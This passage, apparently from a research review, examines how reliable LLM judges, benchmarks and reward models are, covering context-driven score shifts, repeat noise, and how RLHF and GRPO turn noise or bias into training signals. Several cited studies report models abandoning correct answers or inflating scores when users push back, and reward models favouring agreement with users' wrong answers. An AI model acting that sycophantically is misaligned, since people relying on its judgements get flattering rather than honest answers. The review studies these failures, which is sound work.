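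The closest evidence with numerical scores is *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), which drew on a dataset of more than 25,000 essays. GPT-4o scored essays and also guessed whether each writer was a native speaker of English. On some sets of essays, its scoring error for non-native writers was larger when it correctly identified them as non-native. However, the students had not told the model anything about themselves, and essays that are easy to recognize as non-native probably differ from the others in grammar and vocabulary. Scoring the same essay with and without a sentence about the writer's first language would avoid this problem.

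### Disputing a score

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether models are more likely to accept an argument when a user presents it as a disagreement than when it appears in a neutral comparison. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions, and the researchers paired each model's answer with a different answer from another model. In about half of the pairs, the original answer was correct.

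In the neutral version, the model saw both answers side by side and chose the more accurate one. In the others, the second answer came from a user as a reply to the model's own. The table gives averages over the eight models:

| How the other answer appeared | Model adopted it | When its own answer was right | When its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 43.6% | 31.1% | 55.7% |
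| Formal reply with full reasoning | 56.1% | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| Formal reply with the answer only | 24.1% | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 53.8% | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| "The answer should be C." | 84.5% | 75.7% | 92.9% |

The first two rows use the same reasoning, so the 12.5-point gap between them comes from presenting it as a user's objection. Of the eight models, only GPT-4o mini gave in less when the reasoning came from the user.

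The bluntest reply, "The answer should be C," was the most persuasive, although it contained no reasoning. It also made the models abandon correct answers about three quarters of the time. Part of its advantage over the formal answer-only reply may come from the formal reply telling the model to take its earlier analysis into account. The blunt reply also sounds like a correction from someone who has the answer key.

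Some evidence comes from AI referees, which give research papers numerical scores. *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that these referees gave in to confident rebuttals that offered no evidence.

The wording of an objection can change the result a great deal. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) examined SycEval, a benchmark that tests whether models give in more to objections made before or after they answer. Some of its early objections named a different answer, while the corresponding late ones just told the model it was wrong. Naming an answer made small open models follow the user 14 to 50 percentage points more often. When both early and late objections named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of five tests.

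When a user disputes a score, "this deserves more" and "this deserves a 9" are different tests. The second also gives the model a number, and numbers from an earlier judge can change a score even when no user is complaining.

Gupta and colleagues also point out that testing each objection only once without sampling can understate how often a model changes its answer. If a model changes its answer 20% of the time, its most likely reply is still to keep it, so the measured rate would be zero.

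The method of grading the replies also affects the results. *FIGS* (2026) repeated part of SycEval on 400 examples, using the same replies but a different model to grade them, and the number flagged as sycophantic fell from 93 to 40. SycEval also counts a reply as sycophantic when the model corrects a wrong answer after an objection. This would be a poor rule for judging changes to marks, because appeals exist to correct mistakes.

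*Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (2025) describes a course in which students appealed 185 grades that a language model had helped to give, and 137 of the appeals (74%) changed the grade. Some of the complaints were clearly reasonable, such as those about getting no credit for a partly correct answer or having C++ mistaken for Java. The course had no comparison group of baseless appeals, so the high success rate could reflect poor initial grading, a judge that readily changes grades on appeal, or both.

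### When is a shift an error?

A user's remark, like an earlier judge's score, can be evidence about the work. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, use Bayes' rule to work out how far a probability should move. If X is a claim and E is a piece of evidence, then

$$P(X \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid X)\,P(X)}{P(E \mid X)\,P(X) + P(E \mid \text{not } X)\,(1 - P(X))}$$

Suppose a judge gives an essay a 60% chance of deserving to pass, and the student then says it is good. If 80% of students with passing essays say this and 60% of students with failing essays do too, the probability should rise to 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.24), or 67%. A judge that raises it to 90% has given the remark far too much weight.

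By this standard, one example in Arvin's study is extreme. On one question, GPT-4.1 nano gave the wrong answer, C, a probability of 20.7%, which rose to 98.9% when the student suggested C. The odds rose about 340-fold, so the jump would be justified only if students suggested C about 340 times as often when it was right as when it was wrong. For the student who praises the essay, the same ratio is 80% to 60%, or 1.3.

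BASIL gets all the probabilities in the formula from the model and checks whether they are consistent. It also compares three prompts: one with no opinion, one with the opinion of an unnamed person, and one with the same opinion from the user. If the model's probabilities for these prompts are 65%, 70% and 80%, the first 5-point rise could be a reasonable response to learning that someone holds this opinion. The other 10 points appear only because that person is the user, and BASIL counts them as sycophancy. Atwell and colleagues found shifts of this kind in several models on tasks such as judging whether an action was moral. The models gave numbers in this study, but the numbers were probabilities rather than scores for work.

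One weakness of the method for scoring is that a model's probabilities can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. If a judge assumes that only 5% of students with failing essays praise their own work, Bayes' rule raises its probability that an essay passes from 60% to 96% when the student praises it, so the judge believes almost every student who does. Someone would have to check the assumption against how real students rate themselves.

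The comparison with an unnamed person also assumes both opinions deserve equal weight. A student knows things about the essay that a stranger doesn't, such as whether a surprising claim came from a reliable book, but also has more reason to exaggerate.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) makes a similar comparison with newer models and multiple-choice questions. Two Claude models (Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) followed a wrong claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, and far more often than either when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert. When the user and a more trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

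The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. Which one they were told made little difference, so hiding a judge's score from the user may not stop the user's opinion from affecting it.

A model that resists users' answers can also resist credible sources. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also adopted a credible source's answer only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, and in half of these questions the model had been wrong and the suggestion was right. Instructions against sycophancy reduced both kinds of change. A school that picks the judge least affected by students' remarks may therefore get one that also resists well-founded corrections.

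Some remarks change what counts as a good answer, even though they are not evidence of quality. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Beyond the Final Prompt*, had GPT-5.4-mini answer the last message of 180 conversations, once with the whole conversation and once with only that message. In 44.7% of cases, the two answers differed enough to change what the user might do, for example by recommending something else. Answers based on the whole conversation also scored 0.49 points higher on a 0-to-4 scale for satisfying the request.

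Each answer was a single sample, so the 44.7% includes differences that would appear between two runs of the same conversation. When the model saw a short summary of the earlier messages instead, 30.8% of answers still differed from the full-conversation ones, but their satisfaction scores were almost equal. Many of the remaining differences may be random variation between runs or equally good alternatives. Random variation doesn't explain the 0.49-point gain, which probably occurred because earlier messages contain goals and limits that the last one leaves out.

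The same distinction applies to marking, although the study involved none. If a student said earlier that the essay is for a competition with a 500-word limit, a judge needs to take that into account. If the student said they were proud of the essay, the tone of the comments might reasonably change, but the score should stay the same under a fixed marking guide.

In an oral exam, the conversation is the work being graded. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes oral exams held by chat, in which a model updated each student's grade after every turn. When another model graded the finished transcripts from scratch, only 35% of the grades matched exactly, though 80% were within one level. Regrading with the original model showed that the grading method caused the difference. The turn-by-turn grades were too lenient at the top of the scale, apparently because the model gave too much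 credit for answers drawn out by detailed follow-up questions. Such answers are relevant to the grade, but they are weaker evidence of knowledge than unprompted ones.

### The missing experiment

A test of self-ratings would need only one essay and eight prompts. Four prompts would present the essay as the user's work, and four as a stranger's. In each group, the writer would rate the essay 2, 5 and 9 out of 10 in three of the prompts and give no rating in the fourth. All eight would use the same marking guide and request for a score, and every run would start with a fresh context.

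Suppose the essay averages 6 when a stranger wrote it and gave no rating. The table shows invented results for a stranger's essay and for three ways a judge might treat users differently:

| Writer's own rating | Stranger's essay | User's essay: judge is lenient to users | User's essay: judge follows users' ratings | User's essay: judge reassures modest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
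| 2 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 6.2 |
| 9 | 6.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 6.3 |

In the stranger's column, each extra point in the self-rating raises the score by 0.1. The judge could be using the rating as weak evidence or just anchoring on the number, and testing an unrelated number such as "page 9" would again help to distinguish the two. A judge that is lenient to users adds half a point whatever the rating. If it instead follows users' ratings, each extra point in the rating raises the score by 0.3.

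The self-rating of 2 is the most informative. A judge that moves its score toward the user's self-rating and one that scores leniently to reassure the user would both give a high score to a user who claims a 9. If the user claims a 2, the first would lower its score and the second would raise it. An experiment with only high self-ratings could not distinguish them.

If repeated scores have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, 25 runs of each prompt, or 200 in total, would be enough to measure the difference between the user's and the stranger's slopes to within about 0.04. An extra slope of 0.2, as in the column where the judge follows users' ratings, would be easy to detect.

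Testing one essay would show only how the judge treats that essay, so the next step would be to repeat the test with a clearly weak essay and a clearly excellent one. A self-rating of 9 is accurate for the excellent essay but far too high for the weak one. If it raises the weak essay's score by a point or more, the judge is giving the student's opinion too much weight.

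## What does this do to benchmarks, rankings and pass marks?

Unstable scores can ruin one conclusion and leave another intact. Suppose three students' essays have the average scores below in fresh contexts, and the pass mark is 6. The last two columns show two possible context shifts:

| Student | Fresh context | Every score falls by 0.5 | Only Ben's score falls by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7.2 | 6.7 | 7.2 |
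| Ben | 6.6 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Chloe | 6.3 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

When every score falls, the ranking stays the same but Chloe fails. When only Ben's score falls, he drops from second to third but everyone still passes.

Repeat noise could cause either mistake in a single run. If repeated scores have a standard deviation of 0.7, scoring Ben and Chloe once each puts them in the wrong order about 38% of the time. Averaging 25 scores each reduces this to about 6%. Extra runs don't reduce the two shifts.

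### Pass marks

A judge that is too severe can fail most of the students who should pass. Amazon's Nova Lite scored the Brazilian essays 148 points below the human scores on average. Sunkavalli found that, with a pass mark of 600 out of 1000, 56% of all essays passed on their human score but failed on Nova Lite's.

Sunkavalli then estimated the shift from 100 human-scored essays and corrected the other scores by that amount. This cut the wrongful fails to 10% of all essays, but another 16% now passed despite a failing human score. About a quarter of the decisions still disagreed with the human scores, because a single correction removes only the part of the shift that all essays share.

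The shift can also depend on the quality of the essay. On two of the four sets of English essays, the judges scored strong essays more severely than weak ones, and on a third set they did the opposite. Adding the same number of points to every essay would then raise some students' scores too much and others' too little.

The number of wrong decisions also depends on the pass mark. In Zhu's study of constructed science answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave credit for 10.4% of the claims missing from the answers but overlooked only 0.1% of the claims that were there, so almost all its errors made answers more likely to pass. Its decisions were 96% correct with a pass mark of four claims out of ten and 90% correct with a pass mark of six, probably because more answers were just short of six.

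Even a small effect on scores can change a noticeable share of pass/fail decisions. Xie and Alanwar calculated this share for a threshold that half the items pass. If an item's place in a batch and the other items around it account for 1% of the variance in scores, moving items to new random batches changes 4.5% of decisions. If they account for 10%, it changes 14.4%. The share of changed decisions grows roughly with the square root of the variance these two factors account for.

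In their experiment with five small models, a new random batch changed 11–22% of decisions about harmful comments and students' short answers. A normal accuracy check would have missed most of these changes. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. It differed by only −0.033 to +0.010 between batched and single-item grading, because some changes corrected mistakes and others introduced them.

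Majority voting also fails to recover all the verdicts a model gives when it grades each item alone. Xie and Alanwar graded each item in 15 random batches, and the majority verdict still differed from the verdict on the item alone in 8.4–17.8% of cases.

### Rankings of students

When grades shift by different amounts for different students, the students' ranking changes. In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Grok 4.1 Fast grade 50 reports from a graduate software engineering course. It graded them in fresh contexts, in one long conversation in alphabetical order, and in another long conversation in reverse order. They ran each version three times and averaged the grades.

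They compared the versions with a consistency ICC, which ignores any shift that all students share. The ICC was 0.37 between fresh contexts and alphabetical order, 0.51 between fresh contexts and reverse order, and 0.53 between the two long conversations. Single runs in fresh contexts agreed better, with an ICC of at least 0.67, even though averages of three runs should contain less noise. So noise between repeat runs is unlikely to be the main reason students changed rank. This comparison is only approximate, because the 0.67 comes from all 180 reports in the course and the ICC depends on which reports are included.

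### A tie that looks like a win

Benchmarks usually rank AI systems by their average scores over many questions. Suppose that systems A and B give equally good answers to the same 20 questions. A program sends A's answers to the judge in fresh contexts, but puts B's late in a long batch, where scores run 0.25 points lower. With k scores per answer and a standard deviation of 0.7 between repeated scores, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

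$$SE = 0.7\sqrt{\frac{2}{20k}}$$

| Scores per answer | 95% interval for A's lead, if A leads by 0.25 | Chance of a statistically significant win for A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.18 to 0.68 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.06 to 0.44 | 71% |
| 25 | 0.16 to 0.34 | over 99.9% |

With one score per answer, a careful researcher would usually report no clear winner, which is correct, but with 25 scores per answer would almost certainly report that A is better. Adding questions instead of repeats has the same effect, because every answer from B loses the 0.25 points.

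The simplest remedy is to score both systems in the same mix of contexts. If half of each system's answers go into fresh contexts and half into late positions, both averages fall by 0.125 and the systems tie again. This works only if the shift is the same for both. If late positions lower A's scores by 0.15 points and B's by 0.35, A still leads by 0.10 after balancing. Even with equal shifts, averaging over contexts can give a misleading comparison when the scores are yes-or-no verdicts and one group of items is more varied than the other.

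Changing the judge can have the same effect as changing the context. If a school scored last year's essays with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and this year's equally good ones with Sonnet 4.6, scores would appear to fall by 133 points, based on Sunkavalli's figures. That is about three quarters of the standard deviation of the human scores, and a principal could easily mistake it for a real fall in standards.

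Messing found a similar false certainty with real benchmark data. On Chatbot Arena, people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. Messing had three models judge 4,676 of these matches with five wordings of the instructions, and used the average over all 15 combinations as the reference value. A 95% confidence interval should contain that value 95% of the time. Intervals based on one judge and one wording did reasonably well with 100 matches, but with 2,000 they contained it only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around that judge's average. Since the reference value is an average of model verdicts, this test measures how well one judge represents the panel, not how accurate that judge is.

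### Why the choice of judge often matters most

Messing also measured which parts of a benchmark contribute most to its error. The main example used responses from four chatbots to 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three judges classified 141 responses as safe or unsafe, with five wordings of the instructions, several temperatures and eight runs of each combination.

The judges' severity, their disagreements about particular responses and their different reactions to the wording together made up 73% of the variance in the average rating. This share stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one judge. Repeat noise and the average effects of temperature and wording were negligible.

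The reason is mostly arithmetic. For N responses, J judges, V wordings and R runs, the relevant part of Messing's formula is

$$\text{Var(average)} = \frac{\sigma^2_{judge}}{J} + \frac{\sigma^2_{response \times judge}}{NJ} + \frac{\sigma^2_{noise}}{NJVR} + \dots$$

In the full safety experiment, the formula divides the noise variance by 141 × 3 × 5 × 8, or 16,920, at each temperature. It divides the variance in judge severity by only 3, because a severe judge is severe on every response and every run. Temperature matters little here too, because it mainly affected the noise in Sunkavalli's audit.

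Some extra measurements are therefore much better value than others. Messing projected that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Adding the remaining wordings and running everything eight times would cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduce the error by only a further 5%.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored with an answer key instead of a judge, differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance. Wording contributed only 2.7%, but Messing had excluded a fifth wording that didn't ask for a letter as the answer. Many replies to it broke off before giving one. Counting those as wrong would have raised wording's share to 70%, so one careless prompt can account for most of the variance.

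Variation between judges and wordings also lets developers inflate their results. Before launching Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 versions of it on Chatbot Arena. Messing calculated how many Elo points (units of a rating system from chess) a developer would gain by testing 27 versions and reporting only the best. With 3,464 votes per model, the gain would be 10 points with human voters, 41 with one judge and one wording, and 7 with three judges and five wordings. A 41-point lead would suggest that one of two equally good systems beats the other 56% of the time.

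### What adding questions can't fix

When the same judge scores two systems, its overall severity affects both and cancels out of the difference, but any bias the judge has toward one of them remains. Messing's analysis did not measure this bias, but *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) did, using nine judges that scored answers from 42 systems on a scale from 0 to 5, three times each. The systems were 14 models with three prompt setups each, and the questions came from three public benchmarks and a set that Anand had selected for how well it separated systems.

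Anand's measure of reliability is the generalizability coefficient, G, applied to systems instead of essays:

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{sq}}{n_q} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{sj}}{n_j} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{sqj}}{n_q n_j} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{n_q n_j n_r}}$$

Here s stands for systems, q for questions, j for judges and e for repeat noise, and each n is the number of questions, judges or runs. The term σ²_sj is the variance that arises because judges favor different systems. With one judge, adding questions shrinks every other source of error toward zero, so G can never exceed

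$$G_{max} = \frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_{sj}}$$

On the MT-Bench questions, σ²_sj was about two thirds as large as σ²_s, which gives a ceiling of 1 / 1.67, or 0.60. The nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an old one, and a duplicate that ran through another provider. Without those three, the ceilings were much higher:

| Questions | Ceiling for one judge, from all nine | Ceiling for one judge, from six current models | Judges needed for G of 0.8, all nine | Judges needed for G of 0.8, six current models |
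|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |
| Anand's selected set | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |

The last two columns assume 30 questions and three runs. The formula implies a ceiling, but its height depends on the judges, the questions and the instructions. With the same eight judges, 38 systems and 33 questions, replacing Anand's general marking guide with MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798, at no extra cost per call.

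*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) shows the favoritism behind this ceiling. Five models scored their own and one another's answers on MT-Bench. Qwen 2.5 7B gave both itself and Gemini 3 Flash an average of 8.02, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave Gemini 8.68 and Qwen 5.99. Correcting for each judge's overall severity cannot reconcile these scores. When a single judge, picked at random, made five calls per question, the top system differed from the full panel's choice 51% of the time. Dividing the five calls among all five judges reduced this to 20%.

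Anand also calculated the smallest difference between two systems that would be statistically significant with one judge. On MT-Bench, it was 0.63 points with 30 questions and 0.54 points with the full 80. Anand then collected 17 improvements on MT-Bench from published papers. All were below 0.54 points, and the median was 0.17.

The 17 improvements could still be real. The limit includes uncertainty about whether a different judge would agree, and a paper needs less evidence if it claims an improvement only according to one named judge. Anand's panel and marking guide also differ from those in the papers. However, the limit is lenient in one respect, because a true difference of exactly 0.54 would be statistically significant only about half the time.

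Variation between repeated scorings alone can be as large as the gap between neighboring systems on a leaderboard. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o Mini score 200 examples per task ten times each. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were about as wide as the typical gap between neighboring systems. *MÖVE* therefore recommends reading its ranking as a few broad tiers.

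Anand's formula has no term for context. A context that lowers every score equally cancels out, as severity does, but only if both systems are scored in it. In the false-win example, A and B are scored in different contexts, so the effect doesn't cancel, and the formula's result doesn't show this.

### Do direct comparisons avoid the problem?

One option is to show the judge both answers together and ask which is better, instead of asking for scores. A harsh conversation history then affects both answers alike.

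Anand's evidence for this is strong. Four judges compared answers from 12 systems against GPT-4o mini's on 24 questions, in both orders. The ceiling for one judge rose to 0.986, with a 95% interval from 0.934 to 1.000. The wide range of systems helped raise it, since some dated from 2023 and were easy to beat, but the ceiling was still at least 0.954 without those older systems. The judges disagreed much more about how many points an answer deserved than about which answer was better.

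However, comparisons have their own order effect. The same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. If A and B are equally good and A always comes first, this advantage would give A about 54.3% of the wins. That could easily be chance after 100 comparisons, but after 2,500 the 95% interval would run from about 52% to 56%, and A would again look clearly better than B.

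Running every comparison in both orders removes this advantage, but always putting the baseline second does not, because the advantage varied between systems with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and reached 25 for one of them. Small differences are hard to detect even when both orders are run. Of 53 published improvements in win rate, 37 were smaller than the difference Anand's method could detect with one judge. Scoring answers separately doesn't avoid order effects either. Xu and colleagues found that the order of criteria and possible scores in the prompt matters.

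Comparisons can also exaggerate trivial differences. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took the answer a judge had ranked lower and made it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed about 35% of preferences when the judge compared the answers directly, but only 9% when it scored them separately. When two answers followed their instructions equally well, the judges gave them equal scores 85–93% of the time, but declared a tie in only 2–7% of direct comparisons, although they were allowed to. The four judges were open models from 2024, so newer models may do better.

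A judge that gives ties so readily can also miss real differences. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt got identical scores. Asking GPT-5 directly which answer was better revealed differences that the scores did not show. Separate scores are therefore safer when style might distract the judge, but direct comparisons are better at finding small differences in quality.

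Neither direct scoring nor comparison produces a pass mark by itself. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, used GPT-4o mini to review 232 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Direct scores and Elo ratings from comparisons ranked the papers about equally well, with correlations to the human scores of 0.42 and 0.41. But of the papers that human reviewers had scored below 6 out of 10, only 4.3% fell below a pass mark of 6 on the direct scores, compared with 66.4% on the Elo ratings.

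The comparisons were no better than direct scores at identifying weak papers. Nearly all the direct scores were between 6 and 8, so almost every paper passed. The researchers had stretched the Elo ratings to fill the scale from 1 to 10, which put many papers below 6. They then repeated the test on all 11,513 scored submissions and moved each method's pass mark so that it rejected the correct share of papers. Direct scoring, which needed about a quarter as many calls, now agreed slightly better with the reviewers, with a kappa of 0.11 against 0.08 for Elo. Both kappas are very low, and rejecting every paper would still have been more accurate.

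A school could set a pass mark by comparing every essay with one that its teachers agree should only just pass. The results would then depend on which essay they chose. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) found that the choice of system used as a common baseline matters as much as the choice of judge. This is partly because a judge's preferences can be circular. For example, it may prefer Ana's essay to Ben's, Ben's to Chloe's, and Chloe's to Ana's.

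## What does this do to reward models and training?

Developers also use scores to train language models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, another program gives each one a score, called a reward, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A wrong reward can therefore change how the model behaves.

Rewards for open-ended answers usually come from a reward model or a prompted judge. A reward model is a language model that outputs a single number instead of text. Developers train it on pairs of answers that people have ranked. Training a language model on the resulting rewards is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A reward model computes its number without sampling, so identical input gives almost exactly the same reward every time. A prompted judge writes its score as sampled text, so its scores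 have repeat noise. Both take the conversation as input, so context can shift the rewards from either.

### Which shifts cancel out?

Reward models usually learn from ranked pairs through the Bradley-Terry formula. If x is the prompt, including any earlier conversation, and r is the reward, the probability that a rater prefers answer y to answer y′ is

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

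Only the difference between the two rewards matters. As Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, point out, the rankings therefore determine the rewards for each prompt only up to a constant. To see what this means for context, split the reward into three parts:

$$r(x,y) = q(y) + c(x) + b\,A(x,y)$$

Here q is the quality of the answer, and c is the part of a context shift that affects every answer equally. A is 1 if the answer agrees with the user's opinion and 0 if it doesn't, so b is the extra credit for agreeing.

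Suppose a student says that a weak essay deserves a 9. An answer that agrees has a quality of 0, and an honest answer that explains what is wrong with the essay has a quality of 1. If agreement adds nothing to the reward, the formula gives the honest answer a 73% chance of winning. A harsh conversation that lowers both rewards by 2 points doesn't change this, because c cancels. But if agreement adds 1.5 points, the honest answer's chance falls to 38%.

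The same thing happens when a developer trains a model on these rewards. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia analyze an idealized form of training that maximizes reward but penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. The result is

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{start}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where π is the probability of an answer and β is how strongly training favors reward over staying close to the starting model. A shift shared by all answers multiplies every term by the same factor, so it has no effect. Extra credit for agreement does. If the starting model agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time, and agreeing answers earn one point more in total, agreement rises to 40% at a β of 1 and 83% at a β of 3. A model that never agreed with mistaken users would have no such answers to amplify.

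The shifts may not cancel if a judge scores the answers one after another in a single conversation, because each answer then has a different context.

### Do reward models favor agreement?

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (*One Bias After Another*, 2026) tested five reward models on questions with known correct answers. For each model, they kept only the questions it got right on its own, then added an answer suggested by the user. Ideally, a reward model would side with the user 0% of the time when the suggestion was wrong and 100% of the time when it was right.

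| Reward model | Sided with a wrong suggestion | Sided with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | over 99% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |

DeBERTa chose the user's suggested answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was correct. It probably got many of the questions right by luck, in which case any change to the prompt could have changed its choice. Luck doesn't explain the results for AllenAI's model, which almost always kept the right answer when the user suggested it but changed it 58% of the time when the user suggested a different one.

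Fein and colleagues reduced some other biases, such as a preference for long answers, by removing a single direction from the model's internal activations. This did not work for agreement, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions always caused another problem, such as less agreement with correct ones.

Shapira and colleagues measured the same tendency with written answers. For each question on which the user held a false belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. They then had a model write several answers to each question and used a reward model to pick the best. As the number of answers increased, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreeing answers had the higher average reward, and less often on the others. This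 shows an effect of selecting answers by reward, which doesn't change the model's weights. A model that had gone through RLHF was also more sycophantic than its earlier version, but that comparison alone can't show which part of the training was responsible.

Some of the preference for agreement may come from the people who ranked the answers. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of human rankings. In one, the preferred answer was more validating than the other answer in 35.5% of pairs and less validating in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gaps in the other two sets were 8.6 and 1.5 points. Much of this preference for validation was reasonable because the user was right. The worrying cases were those where the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. For these, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena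 but −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. A developer's choice of rankings can therefore affect whether a reward model learns to favor agreement.

### How noise becomes a training signal

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common training method in which the model writes a group of answers to each prompt and learns from how their rewards compare. *FairJudge* (2026) gives the formula for an answer's advantage:

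$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose four answers are equally good, but repeat noise gives them scores of 3, 3, 3 and 4. The average is 3.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantages are −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73. The model learns to write more answers like the fourth, even though it was no better than the others.

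Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the noise, so scores of 3, 3, 3 and 3.1 produce the same advantages. The variant Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so the advantages become −0.025 and 0.075, and the lucky answer is reinforced much less. If all four answers score exactly 3, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that when a reward combines a judge's score with a test of whether the answer works, a judge that gives the whole group the same score adds nothing to the ranking.

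A context shift that lowers all four scores by a point, from 3, 3, 3 and 4 to 2, 2, 2 and 3, has no effect because the advantages stay the same.

When answers do differ in quality, noise can still give a good answer a negative advantage. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, calculate the chance that an answer one standard deviation better or worse than its group gets an advantage with the correct sign:

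$$P(\text{correct sign}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{SNR}}{\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right)$$

G is the number of answers in the group, and SNR is the variance in their true quality divided by the variance of the judge's errors. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the result into a probability. With eight answers and a repeat noise of 0.7 points, the chance of the wrong sign is:

| Standard deviation of true quality | One score per answer | Average of four scores |
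|---|---|---|
| 1.4 points | 1.6% | under 0.1% |
| 0.7 points | 14% | 1.6% |
| 0.35 points | 30% | 14% |

Scoring noise matters most when the answers are similar, so if a model's answers become more alike during training, the same judge will give it a less reliable signal.

Repeated scoring doesn't reduce errors that are the same on every run. Zheng and colleagues had three judge models score 60 group travel plans at temperature zero, along with 55 rewrites of each plan that kept its content. Gemini 3 Flash gave identical plans the same score every time. But changing the order in which one plan discussed its three travelers raised its score from 3.5 to 5.5. Reordering changes the item rather than its context, but it affects training in the same way as a score shift that differs between answers.

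Across the three judges, the rewrites of medium- and high-quality plans for eight travelers had a score variance of 1.10, compared with 0.42 for exact repeats. The 1.10 includes repeat noise, so the wording accounts for roughly 0.7 of it.

### Does random noise average out?

If answers are equally good and the noise is random, each is equally likely to score too high by chance, so the updates favoring different kinds of answers largely cancel out over many groups. Better answers still get higher advantages on average, but noise makes the difference smaller.

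*Rate or Fate?* (2026) works out the size of this effect for right-or-wrong rewards. Suppose a grader accepts wrong answers with probability ρ⁺ and rejects right ones with probability ρ⁻. The gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers is then

$$\frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. As J falls toward zero, learning slows down. At zero it stops, and below zero the model learns to give wrong answers.

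In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of random errors by training Qwen3-0.6B on school math problems with Dr. GRPO and flipping some of the rewards at random. They also tried a correction that uses the known error rates to adjust the rewards.

| Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J | Final accuracy | Final accuracy with correction |
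|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 74.3% | not needed |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| 30% | 40% | 0.3 | 62.2% | 68.3% |
| 40% | 50% | 0.1 | 48.4% | 56.3% |

Random errors did lasting harm here, even though they didn't favor any particular kind of wrong answer. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that this can happen in GRPO when a fixed penalty keeps the model near its starting point, because a weaker signal can't move the model as far, however long training lasts. The damage varied greatly between models. On harder math problems with a J of 0.3, Llama-3.2-3B scored 52.6%, almost the same as without noise, while Qwen3-4B fell from 52.2% to 24.9%.

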